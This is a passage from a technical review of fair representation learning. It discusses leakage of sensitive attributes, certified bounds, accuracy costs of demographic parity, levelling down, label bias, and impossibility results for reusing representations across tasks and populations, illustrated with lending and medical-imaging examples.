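The celebrity photographs let He and colleagues test a wider range of associations, from none to the strong link between smiling and high cheekbones. They chose 100 pairs of attributes before the main experiment and kept the 85 with enough photographs of every combination.

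After LEACE, the average AUC for predicting group membership among people with the same value of Y was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the image model. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage above chance. Most of this leakage remained because linear erasure can leave nonlinear information behind, not because the wrong target was chosen. For CLIP, a linear probe given Y reached an average AUC of only 0.579, and 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations.

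Testing the whole population instead of people with the same outcome changed the AUC by only about 0.003 on average. This choice matters mainly when the task and the sensitive attribute are closely linked, as they were in the X-rays. Across all 85 pairs, TC-LEACE's advantage in usefulness wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

#### The link to equalized odds

The study is about privacy, but conditional leakage also matters for fairness. If Z has no conditional leakage, every decision based only on Z satisfies equalized odds. The proof is the earlier one for demographic parity, applied separately to repayers and defaulters.

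The right test for leakage depends on which definition of fairness the developer has chosen. The amount of overall leakage sets an upper bound on violations of demographic parity, while the amount of leakage among people with the same true label sets an upper bound on violations of equalized odds. When base rates differ between groups, no useful representation can eliminate both kinds of leakage. TC-LEACE does not guarantee equalized odds, because it equalizes only the groups' average scores.

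### Leakage that a model doesn't use

A representation can reveal S even if the classifier doesn't use S. Suppose Z contains one number for signs of disease and another for sex, and the classifier gives the second a weight of zero. A probe could identify everyone's sex, but sex wouldn't affect any diagnosis.

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) offer evidence that something like this happens in real models. They trained image models to detect blond hair in photographs, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Each task had a biased training set and a more balanced one. In the biased X-ray set, 4,975 women had the condition and 4,975 men didn't, while only 25 women didn't have it and only 25 men did. The balanced set had 2,500 images for each combination of sex and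 condition.

The researchers then trained linear probes to predict sex from the layer just before each model's final decision.

| Task and type of network | AUC for sex, biased training | AUC for sex, balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Hair, ResNet-50 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Hair, InceptionV3 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet-50 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| Brain scans, ResNet-50 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

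Balancing barely changed the leakage in the first three rows, but it made a clear difference for InceptionV3 on chest X-rays. So the claim that balanced models leaked just as much holds for most comparisons but not all.

The models' accuracy differed much more. Achara and colleagues found that accuracy for the worst-off combination of sex and outcome was only about 17% to 21% in the biased hair models and about 26% to 35% in the biased X-ray models. The balanced models did substantially better. Sex could still be recovered from their representations, but these models relied on it less when making decisions.

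Removing the direction that the linear probe used to identify sex had almost no effect on the predictions of either kind of model. The biased models must therefore have relied on sex in some other way, perhaps through patterns spread across the image. A developer who removed that direction would have made sex harder for the probe to identify without fixing the unequal errors.

This makes leakage a weaker measure of whether a particular classifier is fair. It matters less for the original purpose of fair representations, which was to protect people from classifiers that nobody has built yet. If Z reveals sex, a later user can rely on that information even if the first user didn't.

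### Certified limits on leakage

No finite set of probes can rule out a better one, so some researchers design encoders whose maximum leakage they can calculate. Luo and colleagues' certificate, described earlier, assumes that the trained probe is the best possible. FARE, which Jovanović and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this assumption by restricting the encoder. A decision tree sorts people into a limited number of cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. This is a form of coarse rounding, and Cerrato and colleagues list FARE among the ways around their theorem.

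With a limited number of cells, a developer can find the best probe without a search. For each cell, it predicts the group that has the larger share of its members there. The developer can therefore calculate the total variation distance, and so the largest possible gap in approval rates, by counting each group's members in each cell.

The counts come from a sample, so the developer must allow for chance. FARE has its own formula for this, but a standard inequality shows the principle. For k cells and n people per group, the true distance is, with at least 95% confidence, no more than

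measured distance + 2 × √(ln((2^k − 2) / 0.025) / (2n))

Suppose the measured distance is zero. The table shows the largest gap in approval rates that the developer could still not rule out.

| | 500 people per group | 50,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cells | 13 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 cells | 54 points | 5.4 points |

More cells allow a more detailed description of each person, but they also require more data to certify.

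A certificate of this kind covers every possible classifier, so it applies even if a user's classifier is stronger than the auditor's. It still depends on the population staying the same, users receiving nothing about a person except the cell, and the records of S being accurate. As in Luo and colleagues' method, the developer must also calculate the limit from people whose data wasn't used to fit the encoder.

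The limit in the table is for demographic parity. For equalized odds, the developer would have to repeat the calculation among people with the same outcome, which leaves fewer people in each sample. In the lending example, only 300 members of A and 200 of B repaid, so with two cells, the smallest gap the bank could certify rises from 13 points to 19 when only repayers are counted.

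## What hiding group membership does to accuracy

An encoder can pass every test for leakage and still make predictions less accurate. If it hides group membership by discarding information that helps to predict the outcome, banks will refuse more people who would have repaid and doctors will miss more disease. Zhao and Gordon proved in 2019 that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when base rates differ between groups and the groups must receive positive decisions at the same rate.

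### A lower bound on error

Let Err_A be the share of group A for whom the decision, Ŷ, differs from the recorded outcome, Y, and let Err_B be the same share for group B. The proof has two steps.

The first compares a group's approval rate with its base rate. If 60% of group A will repay and the bank approves only 50%, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group, because at least that many repayers go without a loan. In general,

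|P(Y = 1 | S = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A)| ≤ Err_A

and the same is true for B. The left side can be smaller than the error rate, since a loan to a defaulter offsets the refusal of a repayer, but it can't be larger.

The second step uses demographic parity. Call the base rates r_A and r_B, and the approval rate that both groups share q. The distance from r_A to r_B is at most the distance from r_A to q plus the distance from q to r_B, so

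|r_A − r_B| ≤ |r_A − q| + |q − r_B| ≤ Err_A + Err_B

The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least the difference in their base rates. In the lending example that difference is 20 percentage points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more. The table shows what happens if the bank can tell exactly who will repay but must approve the same share of each group.

| Share approved in each group | Error in A | Error in B | Sum |
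|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 60% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 10% | 30% | 40% |

At 50%, the bank refuses 50 of A's repayers and lends to 50 of B's defaulters.

Nothing in the proof depends on how the bank achieved parity. The loss is the price of demographic parity itself, and a training penalty or an adjustment of the final decisions would have to pay it too. Accepting some inequality lowers the price:

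Err_A + Err_B ≥ gap in base rates − gap in approval rates

If the bank allows a five-point gap in approvals, the minimum error falls from 20% to 15%. The total variation distance between the groups' representations limits this gap, so the minimum error rises as the representations hide group membership better.

This cost can be hard to see in overall accuracy because the bound counts both groups equally, whatever their size. If group B made up 5% of applicants, a bank that approved 60% of each group could be wrong about 20% of B but only 1% of all applicants.

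A real encoder may lose far more accuracy than the minimum needed to hide group membership. The postcode encoder that switched 150 people in each group achieved perfect parity, but every rule that uses only its output has error rates that sum to 100%. With the true postcodes, the north-only rule's error rates sum to 88%.

Zhao and Gordon also measured the loss in accuracy on the Adult census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. They trained the same network with and without an adversary whose task was to predict sex, and varied the weight on the adversary.

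| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Difference between error rates | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 11.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 11.6 points | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 10.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 10.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 11.2 points | 2.8 points |

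Raising the weight to 5 removed over four fifths of the gap and added less than one percentage point to the overall error. Raising it to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and reduced the gap by only 0.4 points.

The paper also gives two conditions under which hiding group membership should equalise error rates: both groups have the same best rule for predicting Y, and that rule makes few mistakes. The shared rule can't be perfect if base rates differ and Z has the same distribution in both groups, because a perfect rule applied to identical distributions would give identical base rates. On the Adult data, the difference between the groups' error rates barely changed.

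Other methods can achieve a similar degree of equality with a smaller loss of accuracy. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten fairness methods on American census data. On a task about public health insurance, an uncorrected model had an AUC of 0.812. For groups defined by several traits, such as age, sex and race, Zemel and colleagues' prototype method reduced the AUC to 0.630. One training penalty met every limit on inequality in the same test with no loss of AUC. The test compared average scores, which are easier to equalise than approval rates, but the large loss clearly came from the prototype method and not from the goal of equality.

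### The same bound with false records

The bound uses recorded outcomes, so its meaning depends on whether the records are right. At the second bank, 300 people in each group repaid, but staff recorded 100 of B's repayers as defaulters. The recorded base rates are again 60% and 40%, so the error rates measured against the records must sum to at least 20% under parity.

Suppose a bank approves everyone whose records show repayment, then considers approving another 100 people in B whose records show a default. At the second bank, these 100 are the people with false records.

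| Who gets a loan | Error in B against the records | Real error in B, first bank | Real error in B, second bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded repayers only | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Recorded repayers and the extra 100 in B | 20% | 20% | 0% |

The error in A is zero throughout. Equal approval rates correct a mistake only at the second bank, although they appear to reduce accuracy by the same amount at both. At the first bank, the extra 100 loans go to people who default.

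The second bank can't identify the right 100 people from parity alone. If it picked them at random from B's 300 recorded defaulters, only about 33 would be repayers. It would lend to about 67 defaulters and still refuse about 67 repayers, raising its real error rate in B to 27%, from 20% before the correction. To benefit, the bank needs inputs that distinguish the falsely recorded repayers from the real defaulters, and an encoder that keeps those inputs.

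### Why a fair representation may not help on similar data

Jones and colleagues reach a broader conclusion that covers all three kinds of dataset bias they consider, including those that leave base rates equal. They ask whether a fair representation can meet two goals, which they call effectiveness and harmlessness.

A fair representation, Z_fair, is effective if it removes information about S that ordinary training would have kept. Writing Z_ord for the representation that ordinary training produces, and I for mutual information, this means that in the training data

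I(S; Z_ord) > I(S; Z_fair) = 0

It is harmless if, in the test data, it contains as much information about the outcome as the full inputs do:

I(Y; Z_fair) = I(Y; X_T, X_S)

As before, X_T stands for the features that the true condition causes and X_S for those that the sensitive attribute causes. The proof has three steps:

1. If the training data are unbiased, X_S adds nothing to a prediction made from X_T. Ordinary training then ignores X_S, and there is nothing for a fair representation to remove. Effectiveness therefore requires biased training data.
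2. A fair representation can use only X_T, so it has at most I(Y; X_T) of information about the outcome. The full inputs have I(Y; X_T) + I(Y; X_S | X_T). The two can be equal only if the last term is zero, which means that the test data are unbiased.
3. The same distribution can't be both biased and unbiased. If training and test data come from the same distribution, no fair representation is both effective and harmless.

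This result holds for any type of network and any way the encoder hides S, but it assumes that the inputs divide cleanly into X_T and X_S. It also relies on the earlier assumption that ordinary training uses all relevant inputs and ignores the rest. Jones and colleagues accept that the second assumption can fail when data are scarce, and that a fair representation might then help by ruling out irrelevant group features. They doubt that this matters much for large models trained on large datasets.

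The second step also assumes that an encoder can't hide S while using X_S, which isn't always true. Suppose half of each sex has a disease, and an image gives a score of 1 for healthy men, 2 for ill men and healthy women, and 3 for ill women. The image also reveals the patient's sex. An encoder that subtracts 1 from every woman's score outputs 1 for healthy people and 2 for ill people. It uses X_S, but its output reveals nothing about sex and predicts the disease perfectly. An ordinary network might keep both the score and the sex in its representation, in which case the encoder would have removed sensitive information without reducing accuracy.

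The conclusion is more secure when base rates differ. If Z has the same distribution in both groups, then for at least one value of Z, the chance of a positive outcome must differ between the groups. Inputs that reveal the group would then improve the prediction, so Z has lost useful information.

### Tests on medical images

Jones and colleagues tested their theory on the same eleven combinations of medical images and sensitive attributes as Jones and Glocker, drawn from five datasets. For each, the researchers kept the original version and made three biased ones by altering half of the ill patients in one group:

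- For presentation bias, they made the images less sharp.
- For prevalence bias, they removed the patients from the data.
- For annotation bias, they relabelled the patients as healthy.

They trained an ordinary model, an adversarial fair representation, and one that hides group membership only among people with the same outcome. They trained each method and version from five random starts, for a total of 660 runs.

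When the training and test images both came from the original data, the adversarial method was about as accurate as ordinary training or less accurate, for both groups in all eleven combinations. This agrees with the proof, which explains only part of it. The researchers treated the original data as unbiased, so hiding group membership should have neither helped nor hurt. The losses in accuracy suggest either that the original data were already biased or that adversarial training damaged useful features along with sensitive ones. The losses were largest where group membership was hardest to detect, and the researchers suggest that the features for disease and group were more closely entangled there.

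The proof does not rule out a benefit when the training data are biased and the test data are not. The researchers therefore trained models on each biased version and tested them on the original images. The adversarial method improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group mainly when the bias was in presentation and group membership was easy to detect, and it helped little under the other two biases. Where membership was hard to detect, it made predictions substantially worse for both groups. The version that compares people with the same outcome followed the same pattern.

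The association with detectability was statistically significant, but the most detectable groups were again all in chest X-rays, which might explain part of the association. The weak result for annotation bias is a bigger problem for the case for fair representations, because false labels would be the justification for a correction at the second bank. Hiding group membership spreads the effect of the missing diagnoses over both groups without restoring those diagnoses.

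### Levelling down

The usual argument for accepting some loss of accuracy is that a worse-served group gains from it. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, point out that fairness methods can also produce equality by what they call levelling down, which means making every group worse off or bringing better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served.

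The first bank could level down by approving 40% of each group. That refuses 100 reliable borrowers in A without approving anyone new in B. Approving 60% of each group instead gives loans to 100 more people in B, all of whom will default. Both policies satisfy parity and make 100 mistakes, so a developer who looks only at parity and overall accuracy can't tell them apart.

Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among White patients. Suppose it catches 70% of cases in Black patients and 90% in White patients. Developers can catch more cases in Black patients by marking them as high risk when the system is uncertain, but this leads to more unnecessary scans. If they decide that going beyond 80% would cause too many unnecessary scans, they can close the remaining gap only by missing more cancers in White patients.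 For every 1,000 White patients who will develop cancer, the system would miss another 100 without benefiting any Black patients.

Fairness methods tend towards such solutions because they optimize for the most accurate model that treats groups equally. A method loses the least accuracy when it closes a gap by changing the model's least certain decisions, which occur in both groups. Making a few of these decisions worse in one group and a few better in the other therefore loses less accuracy than making all the changes in the worse-served group.

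The researchers ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap between groups closed partly because results improved for the disadvantaged group and partly because they worsened for the advantaged one. Such losses are sometimes unavoidable. If a bank can make only 500 loans, it can't lend more to group B without lending less to group A. But developers often report only the difference between groups, which doesn't show how much of the change came from making one group worse off.

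In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found a more extreme version of this in image recognition. They tested oversampling, adversarial training, fairness penalties and other methods on photographs of celebrities. Averaged over 13 traits, all the existing methods reduced accuracy for the worse-served sex. All but one also lowered the true positive rate itself, although a common measure of fairness in this field is the difference in that rate between groups.

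Their explanation is that large image models fit their training data almost perfectly, so error rates on those data are close to zero in both groups and a penalty on the difference has almost nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new images, where the model generalises better for one group than the other. A method can still shrink that gap by making the model worse overall, since a model that guesses at random has equal error rates in every group.

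Zietlow and colleagues instead generated additional training images for whichever group the model served worst.

| Groups and number of original images | Method | Worst group's accuracy | Overall accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sexes, 10,000 | Ordinary training | 85.7% | 89.4% | 23.2 points |
| Two sexes, 10,000 | Generated images | 85.9% | 89.6% | 25.0 points |
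| Four combinations of sex and outcome, 160,000 | Ordinary training | 61.7% | 87.4% | 22.0 points |
| Four combinations of sex and outcome, 160,000 | Generated images | 68.1% | 85.8% | 12.3 points |

Hiding group membership slightly improved accuracy when there were two groups, but it worsened the usual measure of fairness. With four groups, it raised accuracy for the worst-served group by over six points and lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points. The researchers recommend judging a model by its accuracy for the worst-served group instead of by the difference between groups.

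More recent tests support the concern about fairness methods. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared about a dozen methods, including Madras and colleagues' adversarial encoder, on seven image datasets. They required that no group have a higher error rate than under ordinary training, and they tuned the ordinary models with unusual care. Most fairness methods didn't reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary model, so some earlier claims of progress may reflect poorly tuned baselines. Combining several random alterations of the training images did consistently narrow the gaps between groups without losing accuracy.

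Levelling down can also affect systems already in use. In 2022, Meta settled with the US Department of Justice and agreed to show housing advertisements more evenly across groups. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, note that the company could comply by showing an advertisement less often to the group that sees it most. They paid for pairs of identical advertisements, one with Meta's correction and one without. The correction made the audience more balanced, but the advertisement reached fewer people and cost more per person reached. Splitting the budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, so the loss came from how Meta balanced the audience.

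Philosophers have long used levelling down as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces the objection to Derek Parfit and suggests combining equality with a minimum for each group so that the better-off can't lose. Mittelstadt and colleagues would set minimum standards directly. A hospital could require the system to catch at least 85% of cancers in every group, without changing the rate for any group that already does better.

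### Whether accuracy is the right yardstick

A rule that no group may lose accuracy depends on correct records. At the second bank, approving the 100 people who repaid but were recorded as defaulting raises B's measured error from zero to 20%, so Tan and colleagues' test would reject the correction as harmful to B.

Several researchers therefore argue that fairness and accuracy conflict partly because of how they are measured. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off false when researchers measure both on data they assume are biased. According to *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021), researchers have paid much less attention to what "accuracy" means than to what "fairness" means.

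Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) put the argument in mathematical form in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*. They prove that there are always ideal distributions of data on which the fairest model is also the most accurate, even if the same model loses accuracy on the data at hand. This shows that a measured trade-off needn't be real, but not that any particular trade-off is false. Even if we can imagine an ideal population for the first bank in which both groups repay equally often, its 100 extra borrowers will still default.

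Stronger evidence comes from data with two sets of labels. Defrance and colleagues used records of 856 school pupils with both their actual results and other people's predictions of them. They trained models on the predictions, as a stand-in for biased records. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the predictions but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the predictions did worse on the actual results. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports a similar reversal with students' exam results and labels from annotators whom researchers had primed to be biased against male students. The two studies may have used the same pupils, so they aren't clearly independent. The first is also small, and its actual results may contain some bias too.

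In simulations for *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), a fair model did worse than an unfair one on biased outcomes but about equally well on the true ones, with much less discrimination. But fairness methods don't generally recover the truth from false labels. In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) added false labels to the training data and removed members of some groups from it, but left the test data unchanged. Many fair models became much less accurate and less fair as the bias increased. A simple model trained on the right data was often both more accurate and fairer, although a few fairness methods, including reweighing, held up well.

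The quality of the records also affects which definition of fairness makes sense. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) shows that false labels disturb equal true positive rates but not demographic parity, which ignores Y. If the second bank approves only recorded repayers, its records show a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, but the real rate in B is 67%. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) therefore recommends demographic parity for areas such as credit, where reliable outcomes are hard to obtain, and equal opportunity for areas such as healthcare, where outcomes are often more reliable.

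Better data can sometimes improve fairness and accuracy together. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites cases where researchers achieved this by collecting more data or accounting for bias in existing data. More data can help a model make fewer mistakes about a group it serves badly, but it can't stop demographic parity from reducing accuracy if the records are accurate and the groups' base rates differ.

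Anyone who dismisses a loss of accuracy as a flaw in the records therefore needs evidence that the records are wrong, for which group and by how much. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) instead assumes that unbiased labels exist behind the recorded ones, and that whoever assigned the recorded labels was trying to be accurate apart from some bias. It then reweights the data to imitate training on the unbiased labels. The method can't establish that its assumption is correct, since both banks have the same records.

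An audit could distinguish the two banks. If each checked the original payment histories of 30 randomly chosen recorded defaulters from group B, the first bank would find no false entries and the second would find about ten. Each bank would also need to check group A and a sample of recorded repayers to learn whether errors were more common in one group or went in both directions. Finally, each would have to compare the corrected model's decisions with the corrected outcomes to see whether the extra loans went to people who repaid.

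Such checks are often impossible for old decisions. *FAIRLABEL* (2023) notes that the detailed information behind past loan and job applications usually no longer exists. A bank might then have to audit new loans as it makes them.

If the audit shows that the records are accurate, the bank's mistakes under parity are real. There may still be a case for equal approval rates, for example because past discrimination left group B with less money to repay loans. But that argument is about who should bear the losses from discrimination, and the bank would have to weigh it against the harm that default does to borrowers.

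## Reusing one representation for new tasks and populations

The lost accuracy would be easier to accept if a producer had to correct a representation only once. Zemel and colleagues promised this when they claimed that any classifier applied to their representation would be fair. Later users might need to predict a different outcome (a new task) or make decisions about different people (a new population).

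### Transfer experiments

In a small test of a new task, Zemel and colleagues fitted their prototype encoder to the Adult census data as before, but left age out of the inputs. They then trained a linear model to predict age from each person's prototype probabilities. Compared with a linear model trained on the raw inputs, accuracy fell by less than 7%, while the gap between the average predictions for men and women fell by more than 97%.

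Their proof implies the smaller gap for any linear model on any task, so the test provides little evidence about non-linear models. It also used the same population throughout.

Madras and colleagues ran a larger test on the health records of more than 60,000 patients, comparing people over and under 70. The original task was to predict the Charlson Index, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in the next several years. They then froze their adversarial encoder and trained ten ordinary classifiers on its output, each to predict whether a patient had made an insurance claim that year for a particular condition.

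They measured unfairness as the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates, a sum that can range from 0 to 2. The averages in this table are calculated from their results for the ten tasks.

| What the new classifiers received | Average unfairness |
|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 0.26 |
| Representation from an ordinary network | 0.24 |
| Representation from a network with a fairness penalty on its decisions | 0.23 |
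| Representation from a network whose adversary saw only decisions and outcomes | 0.25 |
| Representation from the adversarial encoder | 0.16 |

The adversarial encoder gave the fairest result on seven of the ten tasks, with only slightly lower accuracy than the other transferred representations. Madras and colleagues reported that it improved on the raw inputs by about 20% on average, though their figures for individual tasks work out to about 40%. The fairness penalty made little difference on the new tasks, which supports correcting the representation instead of one model's decisions. But the improvement fell well short of guaranteeing fairness, and for one condition unfairness fell only from 0.51 to 0.44.

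### Why no representation is fair for every population

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population. For example, suppose a representation tells a bank only whether an applicant has a salaried job. The producer fits it in a city where half of each group is salaried, but the bank uses it in a farming town where most of group B work their own land.

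| | City | Farming town |
|---|---|---|
| Group A applicants with a salaried job | 50% | 80% |
| Group B applicants with a salaried job | 50% | 20% |
| Gap if the bank approves only salaried people | 0 | 60 points |

In the city, the representation contains no information about group membership, so no rule based on it can produce a gap. In the town, it allows a gap of 60 percentage points, even though the encoder and the bank's rule are the same.

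The proof takes this example to its extreme. Any rule that approves some people and refuses others must approve some members of one group and refuse some members of the other. If only those people apply, the rule approves everyone from the first group and no one from the second. The only representation that avoids this problem gives everyone the same description, which makes it useless.

Lechner and colleagues assume that the encoder always gives the same output for the same person. Adding noise can limit the gap in every population, but only by making everyone's outputs similar.

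The theorem is about the worst possible population, and most changes are less extreme. A simple inequality limits the damage:

largest gap in the new population ≤ largest gap in the old one + change in A + change in B

Each change is the total variation distance between a group's old and new representations. In the example, the share of salaried people rose by 30 points in A and fell by 30 points in B, which gives the limit of 60 points. A producer could use this formula to decide when a representation needs refitting, but would need recent data on each group of applicants.

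Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. The example is misleading because changing only the groups' sizes doesn't change their approval rates. Parity fails when the mix of applicants within each group changes.

Lechner and Ben-David (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations*, explain why so many earlier papers reported success with fair representations. The designers had data from the population on which they measured fairness, often without stating this as an assumption. Loan applicants differ between lenders, branches, loan sizes and dates, so a designer will rarely have data from the right population in advance.

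A corrected representation can help under distribution shift, when the population a system is used on differs from the one it was fitted on. Jones and colleagues found with medical images that hiding group membership can improve accuracy for a disadvantaged group when the training data have certain biases that the new data lack.

### Why equalized odds fails for a second task

If the population stays the same, a representation that is independent of group membership guarantees demographic parity for every task. Equalized odds is harder to guarantee because it depends on the outcome, which changes with the task.

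Lechner and colleagues consider two different tasks on one population, where the base rates differ between groups for at least one task. They prove that no representation can allow perfect predictions in both tasks and also ensure that every possible rule satisfies equalized odds in both.

Suppose a bank wants to know who will repay a loan and who will open a savings account. The table extends the lending example.

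| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will repay and save | 150 | 100 |
| Will repay but not save | 150 | 100 |
| Will default but save | 40 | 60 |
| Will default and not save | 160 | 240 |

If the representation allows perfect predictions of who will repay a loan and who will save, a user can apply either prediction to lending or to savings account offers. Lending to future savers satisfies equalized odds because it approves half of the repayers and a fifth of the defaulters in each group. But offering savings accounts to future repayers violates equalized odds, because it reaches 79% of the future savers in group A and only 62.5% in group B.

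Changing the numbers can't make both decisions fair at once. For lending to be fair, the ratio of savers to non-savers among repayers must be the same in both groups, and so must the ratio among defaulters. For savings accounts to be fair, the ratio of repayers to defaulters among savers must be the same in both groups, and so must the ratio among non-savers. The four rows would then have the same proportions in A as in B, so the groups would have equal base rates for both outcomes, which contradicts their repayment rates of 60% and 40%.

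A trivial exception is a pair of formally different tasks that are exact reverses of each other, such as predicting who will repay and predicting who will default. A representation that is safe for one is safe for both. The theorem also requires perfect predictions, which real representations rarely allow, and Lechner and colleagues leave limits for less accurate predictions to future work.

### How the user's aims change the guarantee

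The savings example involves a strange decision, since a bank that wants savers would normally use the prediction about saving. If that prediction is perfect, it satisfies equalized odds automatically. Whether the representation is safe therefore depends on what the user wants, and Lechner and colleagues define a separate standard for each of three kinds of user:

- With a malicious user (the adversarial vendor described earlier), every rule that the representation allows must be fair.
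- With an accuracy-seeking user (the indifferent vendor), only the most accurate rules must be fair.
- With a fairness-seeking user, who looks for a fair rule, the representation must allow at least one that is both fair and accurate enough.

The table applies these standards to the lending example, where repayment within each group is unrelated to postcode. It shows the gap between the groups' approval rates among people who will repay.

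| | Representation reveals only postcode | Reveals only who will repay | Reveals both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user, largest possible gap | 60 points | 0 | 60 points |
| Accuracy-seeking user | 60 points | 0 | 0 |
| Fairness-seeking user | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only postcodes, the fairness-seeking bank must give up some accuracy, for example by approving everyone.

Extra information never reduces the harm a malicious user can do, and it never takes options away from a user who wants fair decisions. For a user who wants accurate decisions, Lechner and colleagues prove that the same input can make decisions more or less fair, depending on the other inputs. A regulator therefore can't declare an input fair or unfair without knowing what else the model receives.

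The theorem about two tasks applies to malicious users. It doesn't rule out a representation that is safe when users seek only accuracy and have enough data to find the most accurate rule. This weaker guarantee may be enough inside one company, but the original argument for fair representations was that nobody would have to trust the user.

### Approximate guarantees for unknown tasks

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, obtained a more positive result by keeping the population fixed and accepting approximate fairness. They describe a representation with two numbers:

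α = total variation distance between groups A and B

β = 1 − total variation distance between people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0

A low α means that the representation, Z, hides group membership, and a low β means that it predicts the outcome well. Shen and colleagues consider seven measures of unfairness, including the gaps in approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. They prove that

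unfairness ≤ C × max(α, β)

where C depends on the measure, the base rates and the sizes of the groups. The producer doesn't need to know the task when fitting the encoder. The limit applies to any later task that Z predicts well, and covers every rule a user might choose for it.

An earlier example, in which Z was "yes" for repayers in A and defaulters in B, shows why predicting the outcome matters. That Z hid group membership, but a bank that approved every "yes" would approve all of A's repayers and none of B's. Z was also useless for predicting who would repay, so its β is 1, the worst possible value, and the theorem doesn't rule out this disparity.

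When base rates differ, α and β can't both be zero, because of the same conflict that limits accuracy under demographic parity. If Z revealed exactly who would repay in the lending example, β would be zero, but α would be at least 0.2.

Shen and colleagues calculate the limits by using linear programming to search for the most unfair case that α and β allow. They tested the method on the Adult data with sex as the sensitive attribute. They trained one encoder only to preserve the inputs and another to preserve them while hiding sex. They did not use income to train either encoder. The first two rows show balanced accuracy, which is 50% for random guessing.

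| | Preserves the inputs | Also hides sex | Guaranteed limit when hiding sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for sex | 84.6% | 57.3% | |
| Accuracy for income | 81.1% | 68.1% | |
| Gap in positive predictions | 17.7 points | 2.9 points | 14.6 points |
| Gap in true positive rates | 9.6 points | 3.8 points | 100 points |
| Gap in false positive rates | 10.8 points | 1.0 points | 52.6 points |

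All three gaps shrank on a task the encoder had never seen. But the limit on the gap in true positive rates rules nothing out, since it is at least 100 points and no gap can exceed that. The other limits rest on the assumption that no probe could do better than the one tested.

The results were much better on MPI3D, a set of pictures of objects on a robotic arm. The researchers treated the object's colour as the sensitive attribute and chose three tasks unrelated to it: predicting the object's shape, its size and the background colour. A probe for the object's colour did barely better than chance, and accuracy on the three tasks stayed high. The theoretical upper bound on the gap in true positive rates was between 11 and 34 points, but the actual gaps were about one point or less. When the researchers made shape depend on colour, hiding colour made predictions of shape less accurate.

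Shen and colleagues accept that their guarantee doesn't cover tasks that Z predicts poorly, but argue that nobody is likely to use inaccurate predictions. That is doubtful for outcomes such as repayment or job performance, where even the best available prediction may be weak. A malicious user also wouldn't care about accuracy.

Shen and colleagues' result is compatible with the impossibility theorems. Lechner and colleagues show that parity can fail when the population changes, but Shen and colleagues hold the population fixed. For two tasks on a fixed population, Shen and colleagues relax the exact fairness and perfect accuracy that Lechner and colleagues require.

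### Tests that reward useless representations

In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers usually test representations in a way that can't show whether they are reusable. Most papers train an encoder on one task and then report accuracy and fairness mainly on that same task.

Suppose a bank's encoder produces a detailed representation, Z, and a classifier uses it to make lending decisions. The bank could replace Z with the classifier's decision, a single "yes" or "no" for each applicant, without changing the accuracy or fairness of its lending. The replacement would be easier to check, because it allows only four rules: approve everyone, approve nobody, approve only those marked "yes", or approve only those marked "no". The single answer would therefore do better in a test on lending, but another team could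 learn almost nothing from it about who is likely to open a savings account.

Pouget and colleagues propose fitting the encoder on one task and reporting its results on several others. They set four criteria for a good test:

- The dataset has enough records and at least one new task.
- The sensitive attribute matters, so that an uncorrected model has a gap in positive predictions of between 5 and 50 points.
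- The new tasks range from closely related to the training task to almost unrelated.
- The tasks are neither too easy nor too hard. An uncorrected model should be 70% to 90% accurate, and more than 5 points better than always predicting the commoner outcome.

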